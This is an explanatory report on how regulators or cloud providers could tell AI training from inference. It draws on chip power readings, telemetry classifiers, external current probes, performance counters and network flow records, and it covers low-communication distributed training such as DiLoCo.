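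However, a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens a chip processes. Suppose an H200 is performing 400 trillion FLOP per second with our 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, it can train on about 9,500 tokens per second or read about 28,600 prompt tokens per second. The arithmetic circuits are equally busy in both cases, so the chip should draw about the same power. To tell from the energy that the chip was training, a verifier would also need to know that it had processed 9,500 tokens per second rather than 28,600.

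Even with a token count, the verifier could not rely on a ratio of three between training and inference. The ratio is closer to two for LoRA, and generating text can use more energy per token than training does. A chip generating text for one user spends at least 2.9 milliseconds on each token, about 70 times as long as it would spend training on a token at full speed. It also draws more power than an idle H100, which Vercellino and colleagues measured at 72.5 watts, about a tenth of the chip's 700-watt maximum. It would therefore use several times as much energy per token as a chip training the same model efficiently.

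The argument could still help a verifier check an operator's account of its work. If a company claimed to be running a chatbot, a verifier who knew the model's size, the number of tokens read and generated, and how many users the chips served at once could estimate how much energy the service should need. The company would need to explain energy use far above that estimate. But an operator hiding training would have a strong incentive to overstate the number of tokens served, so the verifier would need a count that the operator could not inflate.

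Rahman and Tajdari also cite Patel and colleagues' finding that inference clusters draw less power than training clusters. This finding compares power, not energy per token, and Vercellino and colleagues' simulations show that inference can draw more power than training. Power readings may well help a classifier, but only because of how developers usually run their jobs, which they can change.

### Training by generating text

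Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, such as a maths problem, rather than from existing text. The model generates several answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser changes the weights to make the better answers more likely. The updated model then makes another round of attempts. Generating these attempts, which researchers call rollouts, is inference because it doesn't change the weights, even though it is part of a training run.

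Generation takes up much of the time in each reinforcement learning training step. For systems that wait for all the answers before updating the weights, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own tests, the share was 49%, rising to 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights, and *SRT* (2026) reports 65% across four training methods for a smaller model. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half of the time, whatever the batch size. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating answers of up to 16,000 tokens takes 70% of computing resources.

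Most of these figures are shares of time, and the shares of FLOP may be much lower. *sGPO* (2026) points out that generating a token takes far fewer FLOP than training on it. If the program trains once on each token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP (2 of every 8). Its share of the time is larger because memory bandwidth limits its speed. For the same reason, the research group Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve only 5–20% of their maximum speed during reinforcement learning, compared to 15–35% during ordinary training.

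Some training runs generate much more text than they train on, which raises inference's share of the FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) mentions a run distributed over many separate computers that reportedly used four times as much computation for inference as for training. If that ratio is in FLOP, the run generated about twelve tokens for each one it trained on.

It is harder to say how much of a developer's total training this affects. In June 2025, the industry analysts SemiAnalysis wrote that AI companies were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared to pre-training, the initial training on existing text. That may have changed. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used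 to pre-train the underlying model. If a developer divided its training chip time equally between the two, and generation took 70% of the reinforcement learning time, 35% of the total would go to inference.

A verifier who watched one of these runs for a few seconds might see only generation. SortedRL reports that one round of rollouts for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion weights typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers use the same software to generate rollouts as to serve users. Developers can also put generation and weight updates on different chips, so some chips in a training run never perform a backward pass. Those chips must still receive new weights after each update, which creates traffic that an ordinary chatbot server would not have.

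A longer recording could help when the system waits for every answer before updating. In one round that EfficientRollout describes, half of the answers finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last one took about two minutes. Chip activity would tail off, the update would follow, and a new round would then begin at full load. Requests from the public seldom arrive in rounds like this. But idle time is expensive, so developers have been building systems that start new answers before the old ones finish, which makes the pattern less distinct.

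A server can also train a model while the public is using it. The survey *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) describes FlexLLM, a system that handles users' requests and fine-tuning in the same pass through the model. This makes commercial sense because generation leaves most of the arithmetic circuits idle, and fine-tuning can use them. FlexLLM's fine-tuning, like LoRA, changes only a small number of weights. On an H200 running the 7-billion-weight model, it would add a few gigabytes plus activations to memory that already holds users' caches, and each update would take about a millisecond.

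## Classifying workloads from chip telemetry and power draw

No single difference between training and inference is reliable, but a classifier can combine many clues. It learns from recordings of known workloads, then assigns new workloads to a class. In 2026, two teams tested how well classifiers recognise training on current AI chips.

### From billing records to classifiers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers classify their customers' workloads, starting with billing records. A customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The records also show the most computation each customer could have used, so the provider could ignore the vast majority of customers. Because the provider keeps the records, a customer would find them hard to falsify.

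For the remaining customers, the provider would use readings from the machines. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier-scale training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in patterns that depended on how the developer had divided the work, and would have little contact with the internet.

To interpret the readings, a provider would run or simulate known workloads on each suitable hardware configuration and record the results. It could then set simple thresholds by hand or train a classifier on those results. When a customer used one of these configurations, the provider would ask what the workload was, check the answer automatically, and investigate if the classification was inconclusive.

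Some of the evidence that this might work came from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) invited researchers to develop classifiers for recordings of jobs on the cluster. According to Heim and colleagues, classifiers trained on these data reached 95% accuracy at telling apart ten model architectures (designs for a model's layers and how they connect). But the labelled jobs were all AI training, so a classifier that does well on them may not be able to tell training from inference.

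Heim and colleagues also cautioned that in most research of this kind, the researchers ran the workloads themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a cloud provider if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Nine readings, once a second

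Rahman and Tajdari directly tested whether training can be distinguished from inference. Once a second, they recorded nine readings using the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), software that reads the sensors built into Nvidia's chips. Seven of the readings covered how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, and the clock speeds of the processor and memory. The other two measured how much data moved in each direction over PCIe, the connection between a chip and its host computer. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the job.

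Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. The models they trained ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights.

They also compared the chip's power readings in one desktop computer with those from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, the plug reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported, so the chip's sensor seems to have tracked changes in power well. The plug also measured the rest of the computer, which added a fairly steady 76 watts.

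The main classifier examined the recordings in 30-second windows. It received 166 measurements, or features, of each window, such as the average and spread of each reading, how closely power resembled its own value a few seconds earlier, and whether the power pattern repeated at a regular interval. A training step can take a second or less, so one reading per second is too slow to follow the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update in turn. The classifier therefore relies on slower changes and on how much the readings vary.

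Its method is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. The forest combines the trees' results into an estimated probability that the chip is training. It was 98.2% accurate, compared with 89.8% for a simpler method that adds up weighted features. This suggests that the combination of features matters. For instance, a steady power draw might indicate training when memory use is also steady, but something else when memory use is growing.

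Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether a verifier could tell training from inference without using patterns over time. They calculated the arithmetic intensity of 286 inference configurations on an H100, varying the model, the batch size and the number format. About 35% fell within the range they had measured for training. Some language models had almost exactly the same arithmetic intensity when processing prompts as training did.

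For practical use, they recommend two forests. The first uses all the features to decide whether a workload is AI. The second decides whether an AI workload is training, and ignores the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Leaving these out makes it less likely to learn patterns specific to one chip or model, such as how much power an H100 draws when it runs a particular training program.

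The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The paper presents these as results for ordinary workloads, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the 421 training runs that the researchers deliberately disguised.

The more the test data differ from the training data, the better a classifier's score predicts how it will perform elsewhere. Rahman and Tajdari never split a run between the training and test data. But they ran each workload about nine times on average, so the classifier had usually been trained on other runs of the same program. When they held out every run of an ordinary workload for testing, a classifier trained on the other ordinary workloads was still right 97.6% of the time on average. It had therefore learned patterns that apply beyond particular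 programs.

The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on data from eight of their nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until they had tested it on each model. Accuracy was at least 99.4% every time, apparently on undisguised workloads. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore want recordings from a range of hardware, but might not need to retrain the classifier whenever Nvidia released a new chip.

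#### Small jobs and large ones

The runs were far smaller than the ones regulators care most about. They used at most eight chips, all in one machine, while a frontier training run may use tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from runs this small.

They also suggest that communication between chips helped their classifier, which they say learned to recognise traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same machine. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, and the PCIe readings cover a different connection. The classifier may have picked up an indirect effect, such as a drop in power while chips waited for data from one another. It recognised training on several chips very well, but this does not show that it was detecting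 the traffic itself.

The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each and about 65 hours in total, while a developer might train a large model for months. Some of the features describe how memory fills up in the first 30 seconds of a run. A verifier who started monitoring a job halfway through would not have that information, and would also see events that three-minute runs may not include, such as pauses to save the model or recover from a fault.

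The false-positive rate depends on which harmless workloads are tested. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test servers that handle many users at once, which is how companies normally run a chatbot. The 3.06% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a busy chatbot service for training. Their training categories also don't include reinforcement learning, in which a chip may spend most of its time generating text.

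All the chips were Nvidia GPUs released since 2020. These make up most of the computing power that cloud customers can rent, but Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and AMD and Huawei sell others. Each kind of chip has its own sensors, so a verifier would need new recordings and perhaps different features. The approach may well transfer, since all these chips have to perform the same training steps, but its error rate on other chips can't be inferred from results on Nvidia's.

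### A probe on the power cable

NVML readings are useful only if the operator cannot forge them, so Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip from outside. They used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and produces a voltage only when the current inside changes. The classifier therefore had data on how the chip's power draw fluctuated, but not on its average. The probe took about 10 million samples per second, and each recording lasted five seconds.

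The researchers recorded 17 language models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, running on a single H200. Each model performed inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the program processes several batches before each optimiser update. The researchers recorded another 25 workloads that they classed as non-AI, including an idle chip. They recorded each workload ten times, so the main data set contained 930 traces.

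Their classifier used two random forests, as Rahman and Tajdari recommend. One separated AI from other work, and the other separated training from inference. The classifier received 30 features, most of which described how much of the fluctuation was slow and how much was fast. For example, a chip that alternates between two levels of power ten times a second produces a strong signal at 10 hertz (cycles per second) and weaker ones at higher frequencies. The coil responds only above about 34 hertz, so it would miss the slowest part of this pattern and detect the rest.

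Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on models that were absent from its training data. It classified 97% of the recordings correctly. A classifier that labeled every recording "training" would have scored 55%, because training made up 510 of the 930 recordings. Their classifier scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight, which suggests that it did slightly worse on inference and non-AI work than on training.

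For each model, training and inference used the same batch size, and each text was 512 tokens long, so the classifier could not tell the two tasks apart by batch size. It had to rely on differences in how the chip worked, and the optimiser update seems to have provided the clearest one.

A cheaper, slower instrument would probably work almost as well. When the researchers kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 per second, the classifier was still right 94.6% of the time. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20,000 hertz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 hertz. A slower instrument may also be better for confidentiality, since Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier attacks that recovered models' architecture and weights from physical traces.

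Their inference recordings are less realistic than their training recordings, because the models only read prompts and never generated answers. Reading prompts closely resembles the forward pass of training, which makes the test harder in one respect. But a real chatbot server also generates text, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of both generation and the optimiser update. A server that switches between reading prompts and generating answers could therefore produce dips in power that a classifier mistakes for updates. The experiment did not measure how often this would happen.

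The researchers adjusted the gradient accumulation settings so that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. For two of the models, which had 13 and 14 billion weights, they processed only two batches before each update so that the cycle would fit. If a developer's training step takes longer than five seconds, some five-second recordings will contain no update. In the reinforcement learning runs described earlier, where one round of generation can take more than 15 minutes, most five-second recordings would contain no update.

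The non-AI workloads were short routines that the chip repeated continuously, such as sorting numbers, copying data and multiplying matrices. AI programs also use some of these routines. A climate simulation combines many routines and may have its own rhythm, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably a probe would distinguish it from training. Gargiulo and Kulp also note that they used only one H200. They find Rahman and Tajdari's success with unfamiliar GPU models encouraging, but other chips have different power circuits, and the two methods measure different things.

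In both studies, detection rates fell for some training that researchers had deliberately disguised. For kinds of disguise the classifier had not seen before, the rates ranged from about 43% to 100%. The 97% and 98.2% are therefore better guides to how often a classifier would recognise training by an operator who isn't trying to avoid detection.

### Counting operations inside the chip

A verifier could also read much more detailed data from the chip. Modern chips contain performance counters, which count events such as calculations performed and bytes loaded from memory. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used these counters to check AI models without reading their weights. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave uses 24 counters for each small program that runs on the chip, and identifies kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy.

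That range is lower than Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%, but they separated training from everything else, whereas Wave's task was to find differences within inference. Two inference jobs both consist of forward passes, so they may differ only in the size or design of the model.

The paper's code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, shows how counters can reveal a model's size. The number of operations in a matrix multiplication depends on the dimensions of the matrices, and a larger language model has larger matrices or more layers. The program therefore searches for model dimensions consistent with both the counter readings and a claim about the model's size.

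One set of tests concerns a cloud service that promises a model of at least a certain size. A customer might want to check that the company has not substituted a smaller, cheaper one. The researchers tested claims 25% below or above the actual size of several versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. If the claimed minimum is too high, the program should find that a smaller model could explain the readings. Another set tests whether a model exceeds a claimed maximum, which is closer to what a regulator might want to know.

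Detailed counters are slow to read. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave increases running time by 1,200–5,300%, so an hour of work would take 13 to 54 hours. Much of the delay comes from Nsight Compute, the software that collects the readings, which Nvidia made for debugging and speeding up code. No company would accept such a delay on all of its work. But the model-size tests needed only two generated tokens each, so a verifier might be able to examine brief samples without slowing the service much overall.

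A verifier can also use counters to compare a job with a trusted recording instead of sorting it into a broad class. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes this approach, known as golden-model validation, as a way to protect GPU programs from attack. It could suit an operator that had agreed to run one approved program, much like the weather centre in Delhi. A library of trusted recordings would be much harder to maintain for a cloud provider whose customers change their programs every day.

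### How many alarms would be right

A classifier can be right 98% of the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a regulator allows a data centre to run inference but not training, and one job in 100 is secretly training. Out of 10,000 jobs, 100 are violations and 9,900 are harmless. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch 99 of the violations and wrongly flag 303 harmless jobs, so only about one alarm in four would be right.

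In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, more than 97% of the alarms were right, because well over half of their runs were training. The proportion of violations is called the base rate, and the value of an alarm depends heavily on it:

| Violations per 10,000 jobs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
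| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

When violations are rare, the classifier is more useful for clearing jobs than for accusing operators. In the example with 100 violations, about 9,600 jobs would raise no alarm, and only one of them would be a violation. The regulator could leave those alone and examine the other 402. This would greatly reduce the regulator's work if examining a job meant asking the operator a question, but 303 unnecessary inspections of a company's code would probably be unacceptable.

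A verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring the classifier to be more certain before it flags a job, but it will then miss more violations. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator searching for secret training would accept more false alarms to miss very few violations, while a cloud provider would rather avoid bothering legitimate customers. Either could adjust the threshold without training a new classifier.

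#### Looking again

The error rates apply to 30-second windows, and most large jobs last much longer. A verifier who watched a chip for a day would have 2,880 windows. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 88 of them would be flagged as training if the chip ran only inference. A rule based on the share of windows flagged would therefore be better than one that treats any single flag as a violation.

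This would work very well if the errors were independent, so that a mistake about one window did not make a mistake about the next more likely. If the regulator in the example checked each job twice and acted only when both checks raised an alarm, it would still catch about 98 of the 100 violations but would flag only 9 harmless jobs instead of 303. More than 90% of the jobs it flagged would be violations.

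The classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent across checks when a job keeps doing the same thing. If a server processes long prompts all day and the classifier mistakes this for training, the classifier will probably make the same mistake every time. In the worst case, the same 303 harmless jobs would raise an alarm at every check, and the regulator would learn nothing from repeating it.

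Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that many of the errors do persist, at least for a few minutes. Their classifier was right 98.15% of the time with five seconds of data. If its mistakes had come from random fluctuations, two minutes of data, 24 times as much, should have eliminated nearly all of them. But accuracy did not rise above 99.0% at any window length they tried.

Repeated observation helps most when the workload changes or the error has a temporary cause. A server may appear to be training while it loads a model, then look normal once users start sending requests. If a company fine-tunes a model only at night, a verifier who checks several times a day is more likely to catch it. A second kind of measurement can help more than repeating the first if it tends to fail on different jobs. A verifier could compare an alarm from the chip's readings with the number of requests the service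 received.

Starting with billing records, as Heim and colleagues wanted providers to do, would help by raising the base rate of violations among the jobs left to classify. Most harmless jobs are too small to be a frontier training run, so a provider can exclude them without a classifier. If one in ten of the remaining jobs were a violation, almost four in five of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. The regulator could then feasibly investigate every alarm, but it would still need to know that the classifier performed as well on thousands of chips as it had on eight.

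## What traffic between chips reveals

A job on thousands of chips leaves evidence that a job on one chip does not, because the chips have to send one another data. Peisert recognised scientific programs from such messages, and training a large model also produces characteristic messages. What the chips send depends on how the developer has divided the work among them.

### Dividing a model among chips

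Developers use many chips partly because large models do not fit on one. At 16 bytes per weight, training Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3 takes about 6.5 terabytes of memory before activations. An H200 has 141 GB, so training would need at least 46 of them. Training on one chip would also take too long. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention in *UB-Mesh* that Llama 3 took 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. One GPU working at the same rate would have needed more than 2,300 years.

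The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds its own copy of the model and processes different examples. The copies therefore calculate different gradients and have to average them so that every copy makes the same optimiser update.

In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds only some of the layers. It sends its activations to the chip with the next layers, which sends back the gradients of those activations during the backward pass. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer. Each chip then computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these results before starting the next layer. For long texts, developers may also use sequence parallelism, which gives each chip a different part of the text. The chips exchange intermediate results because attention compares tokens across the whole text.

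Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

Most large training runs combine several of these methods, which differ enormously in how much traffic they produce. Liao and colleagues, who work at Huawei, analysed one of the company's own mixture-of-experts models, with 2 trillion weights:

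| Form of parallelism | What the chips send | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---:|
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | 52.9% |
| Sequence | Intermediate results for different parts of a text | 44.1% |
| Expert | Tokens, to and from their experts | 1.5% |
| Data | Gradients | 1.3% |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | 0.1% |

Tensor and sequence parallelism account for 97% of the traffic, and tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. *Switching Efficiency* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common data-centre design that takes advantage of this by using very fast links for local traffic and a slower network for data and pipeline parallelism.

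Traffic between chips in the same machine usually travels over direct links such as NVLink. It never reaches a network switch, the device that passes data from one machine to another, so a verifier who monitors the switches may miss most of the bytes. During training, the traffic that does reach the switches usually includes gradients, which inference doesn't produce, so it is still useful for telling the two apart.

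### The cost of averaging gradients

Chips average their gradients with an operation called all-reduce, which they can perform in a ring. With N chips, each chip divides its gradients into N equal pieces and sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After N−1 rounds, each chip has the total for one piece. The chips then pass these totals around the ring for another N−1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. Each chip sends 2(N−1) pieces, each 1/N of the gradients, so it sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradients.

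For example, suppose eight H200s in different machines each train a copy of the 7-billion-weight model. The gradients take up 14 GB at two bytes each. Each chip must send 2 × 7/8 × 14 = 24.5 GB per step and receive the same amount. With a thousand chips, each would send just under 28 GB, because a chip always sends less than twice the size of the gradients.

If each chip processes 32,768 tokens per step at 400 trillion FLOP per second, the calculation takes about 3.4 seconds. Sending 24.5 GB over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a typical speed for an AI cluster, takes about half a second. The link would be busy for part of each step and idle for the rest, unless the program spread the transfer over the duration of the calculation.

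When developers combine data and pipeline parallelism, the traffic follows a more complex pattern. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) plots it for a 7-billion-weight model on 16 GPUs. Pipeline traffic appeared as rectangular blocks, because a fixed number of chips sent activations at full speed and then stopped. Gradient traffic rose and fell in steps. The backward pass starts at the last layers, so the chips holding those layers finish first and start averaging their gradients while the others are still calculating.

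The developer's choice of model and how to divide it among chips determines which chips communicate, how much they send and in what order. Ye, Liu and colleagues contrast this traffic with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable over long periods but random in detail.

### Traffic during inference

A model that fits in one machine can serve users with almost no traffic between machines. Requests and answers are text, and a token of text takes only a few bytes. A company can run a thousand copies of the model without connecting them, because each copy serves different users and the weights never change. Scher and Thiergart want to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, the amount of data they can exchange per second, to a level that permits text inference but not the exchange of gradients needed for training across those groups.

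Models too big for one machine complicate this, because they must be split across several during inference too. They then produce pipeline, tensor or expert traffic much like that of the forward pass in training. But inference should lack the regular exchange of gradients between copies of the model.

Inference can also produce heavy traffic when a provider uses separate machines to read prompts and generate answers, because the machine that reads the prompt has to send its cache of intermediate results to the one that writes the answer. For the 7-billion-weight model, a 4,000-token prompt means sending about 2 GB. An H200 reading 28,600 prompt tokens per second, as in the earlier example, would produce 15 GB of cache per second, while the same chip in the training example would send an average of about 7 GB per second. Many newer models have smaller caches, but a verifier still can't identify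 training by the volume of traffic alone.

The direction and timing of the traffic should be more informative. Caches travel one way, from the chips that process the prompt to the chips that generate the answer, and their size depends on the prompt's length. In an all-reduce, every chip sends as much as it receives, and the amount is the same at every step. But traffic from a busy service handling a steady stream of similar prompts could also look fairly regular, particularly to a verifier who saw only the total traffic leaving a machine.

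### Rebuilding a training run from network records

A provider can learn a lot about training jobs from its switches, as *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to find out why customers' jobs on a large training platform were running slowly. The customers did not tell the provider how they had divided their work, and the usual diagnostic tools require changes to the customer's program. But the provider's switches could already copy information about passing traffic to a separate server without noticeably slowing the jobs.

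Each record describes a flow, which is a transfer of data from one chip to another. It lists the flow's start time, duration, size, sender and receiver, and the switches it passed through. LLMPrism, the team's program, uses the records to work out which chips belong to the same job and what each chip is doing.

The method starts with each chip in its own group. Whenever a record shows that two chips have exchanged data, it merges their groups, since chips on different training jobs don't need to communicate.

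This splits some jobs into several groups because the switches do not record traffic inside a machine. Suppose a job uses four machines with eight chips each. The first chip in each machine might exchange gradients only with the first chips in the others, the second only with the second, and so on. The records would then show eight groups, each spread over the same four machines. LLMPrism uses the provider's map of the data centre to merge groups that occupy exactly the same machines.

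Next, LLMPrism looks for the boundaries between training steps. Flows between two chips follow one another closely during a step, with a longer gap before the next step. LLMPrism uses a statistical method to estimate the probability that the pattern of gaps has just changed, and marks a boundary when that probability exceeds 95%.

LLMPrism then works out whether each pair of chips is using data or pipeline parallelism. Pipeline flows between two chips are all the same size, because each carries activations for an equal share of the batch. Data parallelism requires averaging gradients, which involves much more data, and the software usually splits that data into flows of different sizes. LLMPrism counts the distinct flow sizes between the two chips in each step. If the most common count is one, it labels the pair as pipeline, and otherwise as data.

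Missing records can make a data-parallel pair of chips look like a pipeline pair, so LLMPrism checks the labels for consistency. If chip A averages gradients with chip B, and B with chip C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group. LLMPrism corrects any label that contradicts this.

Finally, LLMPrism reconstructs a timeline for each chip. It takes the end of a burst of gradient traffic as the end of a training step and treats the gaps between transfers as time spent calculating.

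#### How well it worked

Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping method on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism found 19 training jobs from one minute of records. They checked the result by hand with the teams that ran the jobs and report 100% accuracy.

The researchers tested the labels on five other jobs, each using 1,024 GPUs, for which they knew how the developers had divided the work. With one minute of records, LLMPrism labelled 96% of pairs correctly before checking for consistency and 100% afterwards. With ten minutes of records, it labelled 99.6% correctly before the check. For another 1,024-GPU job, the researchers compared the reconstructed timeline with a detailed log from the training software and found an error of no more than 0.3%.

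The 100% figure means that LLMPrism separated training jobs from one another. The results do not show that network records can distinguish training from other workloads, because the platform existed to train language models and LLMPrism could assume that any group of communicating chips was a training job. It would also have grouped the chips running a climate simulation or a chatbot too large for one machine.

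A verifier could try to turn the later stages into a test for training, for example by looking for a burst of gradient traffic at the end of each step. The verifier would need to check this test on large inference services and on simulations, which also repeat the same calculation and exchange data after each round. LLMPrism might label a weather model's regular, equal-sized messages as pipeline traffic.

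The customers also had no reason to deceive the provider. LLMPrism merges two groups after a single flow between them, so an operator could make two jobs look like one by sending a meaningless message between them. Even without deception, LLMPrism could mistakenly merge two jobs that shared exactly the same machines, and a job confined to one machine would not appear in the records. An operator could make pipeline messages harder to recognise by splitting or padding them. Hiding the existence of gradient traffic would be more difficult, because the data still have to reach the other chips.

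### What encryption hides

Encryption would prevent a verifier at the switch from reading gradients or prompts, but LLMPrism does not use the content of messages. As long as the switch can see where each encrypted message is going, the sender, receiver and time remain visible, and the size usually changes only slightly.

An operator can conceal more by bundling all the traffic between two buildings into one encrypted stream. Someone watching the cable would then see the total volume and how it changed over time, but not which chips were communicating. The operator could also hide the timing of the real traffic by sending meaningless data whenever the chips were not communicating. This would interfere much more with real traffic on a link that has to carry gradients at full speed than on one that is mostly idle.

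Flow records suit a verifier who wants to avoid seeing weights or users' data, but they can still reveal information the operator wants to keep private. LLMPrism used them to recover how customers had divided their jobs, which the customers had chosen not to tell the provider. A verifier who wanted to check a job by running it again might also need to record the traffic's content, and that content would need much stronger protection.

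### Training with little communication

Ordinary data parallelism is impractical over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending the 24.5 GB from the earlier example would take 54 minutes per training step, while the calculation would take 3.4 seconds.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which makes such exchanges much rarer. Several groups of chips, often called learners, start with the same weights. Each trains on its own data for many steps, then calculates how much each weight has changed. The learners average these changes and use a second optimiser, which treats the average as a gradient, to update the shared model. They all continue training from the new weights.

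According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo lets learners train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example with eight H200s, each chip would then send 24.5 GB about once every half hour instead of every 3.4 seconds. Its average traffic would fall from about 7 GB per second to 14 MB per second.

An exchange would still produce a large burst of traffic. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips continue training. Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the changes to fewer digits or sending only the largest ones. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

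Google's latest version makes the traffic steadier still. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the model into 24 fragments, mostly similar in size, and exchange one at every step. Each learner sends its fragment to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors and combines whatever has arrived, so no learner has to wait for the others. A verifier watching the link between sites would see a fairly constant stream to and from the central program, without the large bursts of gradients that LLMPrism uses to find the end of a step.

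Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that eight data centres would need to train a 5-billion-weight model with one-second steps. Ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the data centres calculating 95% of the time. The researchers' own method needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with 4-bit numbers.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about as much as 400 to 1,000 video streams at 5 megabits per second each. The run was more than 20 times faster than ordinary data parallelism over the same distances. The researchers concede that this speed comparison is somewhat contrived, since a company planning an ordinary run would have arranged faster links.

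Less communication can make training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates that going from one DiLoCo learner to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation, and that 10,000 learners might need six times as much computation to reach the same quality. The newer method may reduce this loss, since it performed about as well as ordinary training in Google's tests with eight learners and models of up to 9 billion weights. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes coordination further by letting the learners' weights remain slightly different after each exchange.

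#### The largest runs so far

Groups of volunteers and small companies have used these methods to train increasingly large models over the internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Epoch AI reports that participants in the run typically trained for 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger run, which anyone could join. It used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that sends only some of the changes, in compressed form. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduces the method, puts the training data at a trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the run took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.5% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the former US reporting rule.

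Participants don't always need a chip that can hold the whole model. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The run used pipeline parallelism and a technique that cut traffic between stages to about a hundredth of its usual volume.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because the computers that generate answers don't have to exchange gradients. They receive new weights from time to time and send back text. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a training run in which more than 800 computers contributed answers to train a 32-billion-weight model. The computers could use weights that were a few updates old, which gave newer weights time to arrive.

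In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier runs. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold per year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would continue. It thought the methods could probably work at that scale, but small developers would struggle to assemble enough chips, and large companies could build more efficient data centres instead.

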